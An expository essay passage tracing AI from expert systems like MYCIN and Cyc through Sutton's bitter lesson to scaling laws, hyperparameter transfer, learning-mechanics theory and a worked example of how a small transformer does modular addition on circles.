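The first principles of chemistry, the closest thing here to a compact theory, removed only 16 percent of the structures that the earlier steps had left. The NMR rules then removed all but one. Lenat and Feigenbaum presented this as a triumph for specific knowledge, but the result also depended on an extra measurement, because the rules are useless without NMR data.

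### MYCIN and the limits of expertise

Programs of this kind became known as expert systems. The most famous was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections. It had several hundred rules. One was, roughly, that if a bacterium is round, grows in chains and keeps a particular violet stain, there is fairly strong evidence that it is a streptococcus. To identify the organism responsible for an infection, MYCIN found the rules that could answer that question and asked the doctor for any facts those rules needed. This reasoning was simple, and almost everything MYCIN could do came from the rules.

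Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists judged prescriptions from MYCIN and nine people without knowing which were the computer's. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* explains that an earlier trial without blinding had been hard to interpret. The specialists found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65 percent of the time, while the scores of the five medical school faculty members ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 percent. With 80 judgements each, MYCIN led the best of them by two judgements. That is effectively a tie, but matching specialists was remarkable for a program with a few hundred typed rules.

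Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for a program to do many useful jobs competently. They admitted that such programs failed abruptly outside their subject. In their example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. A person whose expertise didn't cover the case would still know that cars don't catch diseases.

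### Cyc

Lenat thought the solution was more knowledge, of a much more ordinary kind. Someone who hears "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" knows that the speaker was flying, because statues that large don't move. He and Feigenbaum guessed that people share perhaps a million such facts. They also conjectured that a machine with enough knowledge would need no new reasoning methods.

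Lenat had begun to test this in 1984 with Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. His team typed in, for example, that people can't eat while asleep or remember events that haven't happened yet, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table (Lenat, 1995). He expected Cyc to read books and learn the rest by itself once it had enough of this knowledge.

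Cyc's backers described it as ready for practical use after 31 years of work, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or roughly $7 an assertion, and judges that the project failed because the promised breakthrough never came. Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining symbolic programs with neural networks, is more favorable in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, where he credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make the symbolic half work.

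One failed project can't show whether its central idea was wrong or its team carried it out badly, but a comparison with language models helps. Lenat believed that people had to type in facts like the one about peanut butter because they are too obvious for anyone to publish. Yet models trained on text easily answer questions about such facts. They evidently pick up the facts indirectly, from millions of sentences whose writers took them for granted. Lenat seems to have been right that a capable machine needs an immense stock of ordinary knowledge, but wrong that people had to enter it by hand.

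### No "Three Laws of Motion"

Herbert Simon, who had helped build GPS, gave an invited talk at the 1993 national conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He wrote in the abstract, "There are no 'Three Laws of Motion' of AI" (Simon, 1993). He was objecting to a trend in the field's main journal, where theorems about intelligence were displacing reports on programs that worked. He said most of what researchers knew came from building many programs and noticing what the good ones had in common.

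Simon expected AI's general principles to be mostly "laws of qualitative structure" and compared AI to molecular biology and geophysics. He and Newell had explained the phrase in a 1975 lecture, with examples such as the germ theory of disease. Doctors learned from germ theory what to look for and why to wash their hands, even though it has no equation and doesn't identify the microbe behind a particular illness. By that standard, AI already had a few principles, including heuristic search.

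*Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* makes a related complaint about the comparison with physics. To predict a comet's path, an astronomer needs the law of gravity and the comet's starting position and speed. Physicists get most of their predictive power from the law, so AI researchers who follow the analogy are tempted to look for a law of reasoning and neglect the starting facts. A comet's starting facts are six numbers, whereas Cyc's were 30 million assertions, a set Lenat considered incomplete.

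In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) doubted that the field had shifted from search toward knowledge as much as its slogans claimed. He noted that search kept appearing in expert systems, and that when it didn't, the problems were very easy for a program with that much knowledge. Search and knowledge can partly replace each other. In the earlier example, knowledge that narrows ten moves to two at each step would cut the number of sequences from 10²⁰ to about a million, and the search time from three million years to one second. The practical difficulty was getting knowledge that good without paying experts to dictate it.

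### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training programs by reward, drew a much-quoted lesson from machine learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods which can use more computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". In his account, researchers usually plan as if computing power were fixed, which makes building in what they know one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in twenty. Built-in knowledge doesn't grow with it, and can hinder progress. Sutton expects two methods, search and learning, to keep improving as computing power grows.

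He gave four cases:

- **Chess.** Many researchers tried to encode how masters think, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching very deeply on special hardware.
- **Go.** Programs again relied on human understanding of the game, until search combined with learning from self-play overtook them about 20 years later.
- **Speech.** In a US government competition in the 1970s, some teams used facts about words and the vocal tract. Statistical methods, which estimate from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another, won out, and neural networks later improved on them with still less built-in knowledge.
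- **Vision.** Programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes lost to neural networks that learn their own features.

Go is the strongest case. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was trained on human games. A year later, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from random play, giving it only the rules, and it beat the earlier version 100 games to none. This showed that human examples were unnecessary, at least for a game with exact rules and a clear winner.

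Chess and speech recognition are less clear cases, because the general method won with the help of a lot of human knowledge. Deep Blue judged positions by about 8,000 features, many of which its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. The speech program that met the competition's targets in 1976 searched a network compiled from a hand-written grammar and pronunciation guide.

GPS was a general method, but Sutton's list omits it, and sixty years of faster computers didn't make it successful. Search alone scales badly, since ten possible moves at each of 20 steps make 10^20 sequences. In the Go programs, a trained network proposed a few promising moves and estimated who was winning, so the search could skip nearly everything else. These programs still traded search against knowledge, as Newell had described, but the knowledge now came from learning.

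A list of famous victories can be cherry-picked, so direct comparisons are more useful. OpenAI published one in February 2025, using problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for schoolchildren. One model used strategies that engineers had designed for the contest, such as ways of grouping and ranking candidate programs, and placed around the middle under the contest's normal rules. A later model, o3, with more reinforcement learning and no hand-designed strategies, scored high enough for a gold medal on the same problems. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a similar result from reinforcement learning research, in which general techniques for stabilising neural networks did better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

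### What people still build in

Within a week of Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a rebuttal, *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that Sutton's vision example depends on human ingenuity, because people designed convolutional networks around what they knew about images. That design leaves the network much less to learn. Connecting every point in a 100-by-100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 100 million adjustable strengths, while a three-by-three convolutional filter takes only nine because the network reuses it across the whole image. Brooks also complained that these networks need vastly more examples than a child does, and that computing power wouldn't keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

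Sutton had conceded in the essay that vision networks use convolution, but results over the next few years made that concession look less important. In 2020 researchers at Google cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, the design behind most language models, which has very little built-in knowledge of images. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million photographs, but slightly better when trained on 300 million. DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that convolutional networks given the same computing power did about equally well, so at that scale the assumption built into convolution hardly helped or hurt. Built-in knowledge of this kind seems to substitute for data, and it is most useful when data are scarce.

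Attention, the central operation in a transformer, is also a human invention. For each word, the network calculates which other words are relevant and draws most heavily on those. Researchers devised attention for translation, but it has since worked for images, proteins and computer code, so it is much less specific than a rule about streptococci. Human design of this sort is compatible with the bitter lesson if it carries over to other subjects, and Brooks and Sutton disagree mostly about whether such design counts as "human knowledge".

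The human knowledge in data and rewards is harder to explain away. Developers decide which texts to keep, repeat or throw out, and they pay people to write example answers. Training by reward also requires a definition of success. In Go the rules provide one, but a medical assistant needs a reward that balances accuracy, caution and plain speech, and whoever sets that balance is putting in knowledge about medicine and patients.

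In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton wrote that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex" and told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. Minsky held a similar view of the mind's complexity. Sutton hopes for a simple procedure that discovers this complexity, much as natural selection did, so he agrees with the unified view about the procedure and with the patchwork view about the finished mechanism.

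### Do language models follow the lesson?

Sutton disagrees with the many people in the industry who see language models as the bitter lesson's greatest vindication because they improve so reliably with more data and computing power. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he said that the models use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, since they are trained on everything people have written. He expected them to run out of text and be overtaken by systems that learn from the results of their own actions. Language models would then be the next example of the pattern the bitter lesson describes, in which methods that rely on human knowledge are surpassed. He and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, had already argued in an essay that April, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that learning from experience would overtake learning from human data.

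Sutton also said that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. This is one of the purest recent statements of the unified view, but it is a hunch for which he offered little evidence.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in October 2025 that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within an hour, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. That ability comes from evolution, and Karpathy called training on human text "our crappy evolution", a relatively easy way to give a machine a starting point. His reply is persuasive about what it takes to build a useful machine quickly, but it doesn't rebut Sutton's prediction about which method will work best in the long run.

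Developers have moved some way towards Sutton's view. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a version of its R1 model that practised mathematics and programming with rewards for correct answers and no human-written solutions to imitate. Its score on a hard American school mathematics exam rose from about 16 to 71 percent. It still had to start as a model trained on human text, because a network that produces random letters would almost never produce a correct answer and so would get almost no rewards to learn from.

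Yann LeCun makes a different criticism of the models in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika 2026). He says that developers rely on experts to supply answers question by question, which gets absurdly expensive as the range of questions widens. However many questions they cover, rarer ones remain, and on those a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid. If he is right, the method resembles Cyc, but only partly, because a Cyc assertion added one fact, while a worked answer can also improve a model on questions its author never thought of. Transfer experiments can test how far that improvement spreads.

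### One kind of system, many jobs

The range of work that language models do is now far wider than anything in Sutton's essay.

AI systems now write software and prove theorems. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic's staff contributed in September 2026, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work, according to Infobae (October 2026) in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The determinant of a table of numbers can be calculated in a manageable number of steps. Leaving out the minus signs in its formula gives a quantity called the permanent, and the proofs establish that no manageable sequence of additions and multiplications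 can calculate it for large tables.

Forecasting has little in common with either. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI entrants on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

MYCIN, an expert system built to diagnose bacterial infections, could not diagnose faults in a car. A single approach now produces systems that write programs, do pure mathematics and forecast world events at or near the level of professionals. The strong patchwork view, that each of these tasks needs its own separately built machine, was therefore already wrong in 1990, though the trained networks may still contain a patchwork of specialized mechanisms.

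### Where they slip

The unevenness shows up on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try. But when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slight rewordings, their average fell to 86 percent.

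That fall may be less serious than it sounds. A model that slips at random on 3 percent of tries would get a question right five times in a row only 86 percent of the time, even if it understood every question. Random slips still matter to someone who wants a machine to work unattended for a week. The pattern of the errors is more informative. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped a lot with text but much less with pictures.

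LeCun offers a possible reason, though he was talking about video. A language model predicts the next word by giving a probability to every word in a list of, say, 100,000. Nobody can do that for images, because even a black-and-white picture ten dots wide and ten high has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about a thousand billion billion billion. LeCun worked on prediction from video for at least ten years and was surprised that the simple version succeeded with text first. He now trains networks to predict an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out details that no one could foresee. If he is right, language models succeed partly because text draws on a limited list of words, and the method is a little less general than it looks.

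Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe another divide, a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results someone can verify and open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof or run a program against tests in seconds, so a model can practise millions of times and get a reliable reward each time. No such check exists for a wise hiring decision or a good history of the First World War, though both take as much general intelligence as a proof does, and arguably more. The gap follows the availability of automatic checks, as one would expect if much of the recent progress came from training on particular kinds of task.

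### One method or many lessons?

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the best single case for separating the two influences. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with two specialised systems, one of them for geometry, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. Some solutions took days. In 2025 it reached gold with a version of its general Gemini model, which worked from the problems in English and finished within the contest's limit of four and a half hours a day. Within a year, a general model had outperformed the specialised systems, as Sutton would have predicted. But DeepMind said it had also given the model a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on tackling Olympiad questions.

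Most of the record since then is similarly mixed. Developers use nearly the same procedure for every subject, training a model to predict text, imitate good answers and then practise for rewards, but the training material is increasingly specific. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on practice environments, which are simulated workplaces and programs where a model can attempt a task and get a score. A company wouldn't consider spending that much if general training alone taught a model to do office work. Epoch AI's finding that Claude models were better at computer tasks than at mathematics, relative to their overall level, is also consistent with the use of specific training material.

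Tools also account for part of the breadth. A model that writes a short program to do its arithmetic is using a specialised mechanism that someone else built, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions that the proof checker Lean can verify line by line. A score for a model with a calculator, a search engine and a proof checker therefore measures the model and its tools together. Using tools is not a fault, since people rely on them too, as accountants do on spreadsheets.

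Outsiders can't put percentages on these shares, because the companies keep most of their training data secret. It seems that one general procedure explains why the same kind of system can learn so many jobs, while task-specific material explains much of why it is excellent at some and ordinary at others. GPS needed a person to write a new table of differences for every puzzle. Today's systems need someone to find examples and decide what counts as a good answer, though machines now do a growing share of that work in programming and mathematics.

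## Measured regularities in the training of neural networks

Developers train their models in nearly the same way for every subject, so they can measure how the results change as a model gets bigger or is trained on more text. Because a company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, it uses formulas called scaling laws to predict the outcome from smaller runs. Some researchers now compare these formulas to the early laws of physics.

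### The Chinchilla formula

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to make their models larger. For a developer with ten times the computing power, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice and trained larger and larger models on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

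Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models. The smallest had 70 million parameters, or adjustable connection strengths, and the largest had over 16 billion. The team looked for the best balance of size and text in three ways:

- **Vary the text.** They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size did best for each amount of computing.
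- **Fix the budget.** They chose nine computing budgets and varied the size within each. A bigger model leaves less computing for text, so the error first falls with size and then rises. A parabola drawn through the results shows where the bottom is.
- **Fit a formula.** They fitted one equation to all the runs.

The equation is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms are the penalties for limited size and limited text. The fitted constants were E = 1.693, A = 406.4, a = 0.339, B = 410.7 and b = 0.285.

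The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty is 0.085 and the text penalty is 0.142, so the predicted loss is 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92. This corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 15 percent. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so Chinchilla took about as much computation to train as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times larger but trained on less text.

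| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |

Three methods of estimating the best balance between a language model's size and the amount of text it is trained on all implied that the two should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computing calls for roughly three times as much of each. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3, and its ratio became the industry's rule of thumb. It answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly on a large set of academic exams, against 60.0 percent for Gopher, and took much less computing to run. The largest of the nine training budgets tested was less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's, so the prediction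 held up over a long extrapolation.

### What later checks changed

The formula contained mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
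| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors instead of adding them. This also made the results look far too precise. A range as narrow as the one DeepMind reported would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, a June 2026 paper, confirmed from the chart that the true range was more than 40 times wider. The practical advice still holds, and the corrected formula agrees better with the ratio of 20 that DeepMind had used.

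*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) examines why Kaplan's team had reached such different advice. It reproduced both results and traced the gap to three technical choices, such as leaving out the computing cost of the network's last layer. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes systematic biases in the parabola method, one of the corrected methods. Some of these biases arise when the sizes tested aren't centred on the best one.

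The constants in a scaling law have to be measured again for each kind of text and each network design, unlike Newton's constant of gravitation, which is the same for every planet. The equation also breaks down at the extremes. With almost no training text, it predicts an almost infinite loss, although a model that guesses evenly among all tokens has a modest one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls scaling laws regularities of "a controlled experimental family, not universal physical laws". That seems right, but an engineer working within one family can still rely on them.

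### Laws for answering and for practice

The ratio of 20 is best only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A company that expects to run a model billions of times would rather train a smaller one for longer. Running costs matter even more now that developers let models make many attempts at a hard problem.

Suppose a large model solves a certain problem 30 percent of the time, and a model a quarter of its size solves it 12 percent of the time. The small model can make four attempts for the same cost. Its chance of getting at least one right is 1 − 0.88⁴, or 40 percent, so it wins if something can pick out the correct attempt. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term for the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

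L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

With a fixed budget for answering, the best model was much smaller than the Chinchilla rule suggests and needed far more than 20 training tokens per parameter. The team trained such models, and they beat the Chinchilla-style ones. All the models it trained had fewer than a billion parameters, so the advice for the largest models is an extrapolation.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises for rewards, follows a curve with a ceiling, as benchmark scores do. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped one:

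R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R is the success rate after an amount of computing C, R₀ is the starting rate, R_max is the ceiling, and s sets how steep the curve is. C_mid is the amount of computing at which a model reaches half of its total improvement. For example, if a model starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent, a C_mid of 10,000 hours and an s of 1, it reaches 40 percent after 10,000 hours, 50 percent after 30,000 and 56 percent after 90,000.

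Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in a long run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on details of the method. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Some methods that led early in training later fell behind, so a developer who compares methods only in short tests can choose the wrong one.

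These predictions don't extend nearly as far as Chinchilla's. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found them reliable for mathematics up to about twice the computing already measured, but less so for programming and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents on a game called Craftax and found that no single simple law described the best use of computing throughout training. There is some evidence of a link between the two stages of training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower loss on text did better after reinforcement learning, with very strong correlations of between −0.93 and −0.99.

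### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Developers must also choose settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. One of the most important is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the connection strengths. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high can make training fail completely. Finding a good value takes many trials, which are practical only on small models.

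The best value for a small network is usually wrong for a wide one, meaning one with many units in each layer. A network's output is a sum of contributions from its units. At first these are random and partly cancel out, but a training step pushes them all in a helpful direction, so the changes add up. If a step changes each contribution by 0.01, the output moves by 1 in a network with 100 units and by 100 in one with 10,000.

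Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to prevent this, and *Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned their answer into a practical method. They called it maximal update parametrisation because it lets every layer learn as much as possible without any output growing out of control. The table shows what happens with the most common training algorithm when a network becomes ten times wider.

| Part of the network | Variance of the random starting strengths | Learning rate |
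| --- | --- | --- |
| Input layer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Divided by 10, as usual | Divided by 10 (usually unchanged) |
| Output layer | Divided by 100 (usually by 10) | Divided by 10 (usually unchanged) |

After this rescaling, the best basic learning rate stays nearly the same at every width. In ordinary networks, it shifted by a factor of about ten as the width rose from 256 units to 8,192. The team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, which then beat OpenAI's published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 percent as much computation as the full training run. In an interview published by the company Imbue, the theorist Jamie Simon compared the method to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if engineers know how strength and weight change with size.

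The method spread quickly. Meta used its own technique, MetaP, for Llama 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites one of the papers behind the idea. But the theory seems to be wrong about why the method works. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues measured how networks change during training in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), and found that the theory's assumptions hold only briefly at the start. After that, weight decay, a routine practice of shrinking every connection slightly at each step, keeps wide and narrow networks changing in similar ways. The rescaling mostly makes early training gentler, and developers can get much of the same benefit by raising the learning rate gradually.

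One likely reason is that the mathematics describes an infinitely wide network after a limited number of steps, but real training takes far more steps than a layer has units, as *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out. The rule also doesn't cover the length of training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs still need lower learning rates, and corrected for this by dividing the rate by the cube root of the increase in length, so a run eight times as long gets half the rate. The original rule has saved developers a lot of money, but it is a good example of Marr's warning that a rule can predict well without being the true explanation.

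### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors argue that results like these are the beginnings of a theory, which they call learning mechanics. Mechanics describes how forces move objects through space. Similarly, training moves a network through the space of its possible connection strengths, and the gradient, which indicates how to reduce the loss, corresponds to the force. A trained network comes to rest where the loss is low, as a ball does at the bottom of a valley.

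They offer five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics:

- **Solvable cases.** Physicists learned a lot from the hydrogen atom, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Theorists can sometimes do the same for networks whose layers only multiply and add, and these turn out to learn the strongest patterns in the data first.
- **Useful limits.** The gas laws assume an infinite number of particles but work for real gases. Infinitely wide networks are similarly easier to analyse than real ones.
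- **Simple measured laws.** Kepler and Boyle found formulas long before anyone could explain them, and scaling laws may be at the same stage.
- **Separable settings.** Engineers can predict whether water in a pipe will be turbulent from a single number, without calculating its path. Learning rates and widths may allow similar shortcuts.
- **Shared behaviour.** Networks with different designs often learn nearly the same thing. Some image generators of different designs produce almost identical pictures from the same random starting noise.

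The most law-like result in the paper is about sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves around a network's current position. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, and then stays close to that value. In a simple valley, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 minus the learning rate times the sharpness. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a sharpness of 15 the multiplier is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it, while at 25 the multiplier is −1.5 and each step lands farther away.

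Unlike scaling laws, this prediction contains no fitted constants. Theorists have partly explained why the sharpness stops rising there, but they can't yet explain in general why it rises. The clean result applies when every training step uses the whole dataset, which is impractical for a large language model.

Simon and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably predict the exponents of a scaling law before measuring them. Some critics say decades of work should have produced a theory by now. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well for only a short time, and that researchers can easily measure everything inside a network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Other critics say the theory is far too simple for language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a full account will take a long time, but say theories of small parts can be useful in the meantime,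 as thermodynamics eventually was to engine builders.

Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to work out the theory alone, and argued that people will need to understand these systems to oversee them. Their point about oversight still stands, but their prediction looks less certain than it did in April, now that AI systems have proved major theorems.

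### Is the missing theory one of data?

*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper makes a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. In the reviewer's account, almost the only practical gain so far is a set of rules for scaling hyperparameters, which engineers could have found by experiment or with a very simple model. Engineers who train language models had also told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind hadn't helped them. Learning mechanics also isn't meant to explain the procedures that a particular network has learned.

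This criticism is mostly fair. The Chinchilla formula has saved companies huge amounts of computing, but it came from measurement, not theory. Maximal update parametrisation started as theory, but Kosson's results suggest that the theory explains less of its success than people assumed.

A commenter on the review argued instead that if a sophisticated theory of the learning process explains so little about language models, the important complexity may be in the data. Python code is obviously more like Ruby code than like a design for a jet turbine, but nobody can derive this from the mathematics of the three tasks. The commenter argued that researchers can't predict what a model will generalise to without a theory of what tasks have in common.

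The reviewer replied that generalisation depends on a network's inductive bias as well as on the data, and that the failure of one theory doesn't show that another will succeed. There may be no adequate short explanation. Simon and colleagues think both theories are necessary. The commenter has a good point about what is missing, since Poggio's proposed laws about data still need testing. But the reviewer is right that this doesn't guarantee that a compact theory of data exists.

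### How separate skills can produce a smooth curve

Scaling laws predict an average, which can hide large differences between tasks. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of 57 exam subjects, including by 12 points in college physics, but worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The formula did not predict these differences. Similarly, Roberts and colleagues could not predict the benefit of extra attempts from a model's average success rate alone, and had to estimate how widely its chances varied between questions. A model with a 50 percent chance on every question will solve 94 percent of them within four attempts. A model with a 90 percent chance on half of the questions and a 10 percent chance on the rest has the same average, but will solve only 67 percent.

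A smooth average can even come from a network that is nothing but a collection of separate skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used skills first. Suppose that half of all tokens require skill 1, a sixth require skill 2, a twelfth require skill 3, and in general a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) require skill k. Each fraction equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so most of the terms cancel when we add them up. For a network with the first n skills, the share of tokens that require a skill it lacks is

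1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) + 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) + … = 1/(n + 1)

A network with 9 skills therefore fails on 10 percent of tokens, one with 99 fails on 1 percent, and one with 999 fails on 0.1 percent. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network about ten times larger makes a tenth of the errors. This is a scaling law with an exponent of 1, even though the network learns each skill suddenly. Real exponents are closer to 0.35, which would mean that the rarer skills together matter much more, and that halving the avoidable loss takes about seven times as many skills.

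The success of scaling laws is good evidence that one training procedure works over a huge range of sizes, but it is little evidence about whether the trained network is simple inside. A network that learns millions of separate tricks could produce the same curve as one with a single ability that gradually improves.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the model's predictions on artificial tasks. They also sorted a language model's behaviour into likely skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies fell off at about the predicted rate. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found a similar pattern in games, where a few board positions come up constantly and most are very rare. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the model to explain why making a network bigger helps less when text is scarce. Under the model, reading the same text again doesn't supply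 examples of new rare skills.

The model predicts the effect of more text less well. If a network must see a skill 100 times to learn it, then in the example above it learns 99 skills from a million tokens and needs 100 million to learn 999. Reducing errors tenfold therefore requires ten times the size but a hundred times the text. In general, a size exponent of a implies a text exponent of a/(1 + a). Chinchilla's corrected size exponent of 0.348 implies a text exponent of 0.26, but the measured value is 0.37 ± 0.02. The original, mistaken value of 0.285 was much closer to the prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for the number of training steps and suggests an alternative, the Domino model, in which the exponents for size and training steps are equal. The Domino model fits published results better, but it too assumes many separate skills.

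## What trained networks compute and what transfers between tasks

Some researchers study the mechanisms inside trained networks, because an error curve doesn't show whether a network contains one mechanism or thousands. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, aims to describe the calculation that a network's connections perform. Researchers test the description by changing parts of the network and checking whether its answers change as predicted.

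### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example of a compact algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 70 + 60 makes 17. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon memorised those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

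The network received the numbers as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. During training, it came to place each number at a point on a circle and to add by rotating. On one of its circles, each number sits 14/113 of a full turn beyond the one before. Ignoring whole turns, this puts 70 at an angle A of 242.1 degrees and 60 at an angle B of 156.1 degrees. The cosine and sine of an angle give a point's position on the circle:

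cos A = −0.468, sin A = −0.884

cos B = −0.914, sin B = 0.405

The network combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.808 − 0.189 = 0.619

This is the point at 38.2 degrees, the position of 17. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and this point, so 17 gets the highest possible score of 1.

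But 25 is only 3.2 degrees from 17 on this circle and scores almost as high. The network therefore uses five circles with different steps and adds the scores. The table counts the circles equally, though the network gives them somewhat different weights.

| Step between numbers, as a share of a turn | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14/113 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35/113 | 1 | −0.990 |
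| 41/113 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42/113 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52/113 | 1 | −0.418 |
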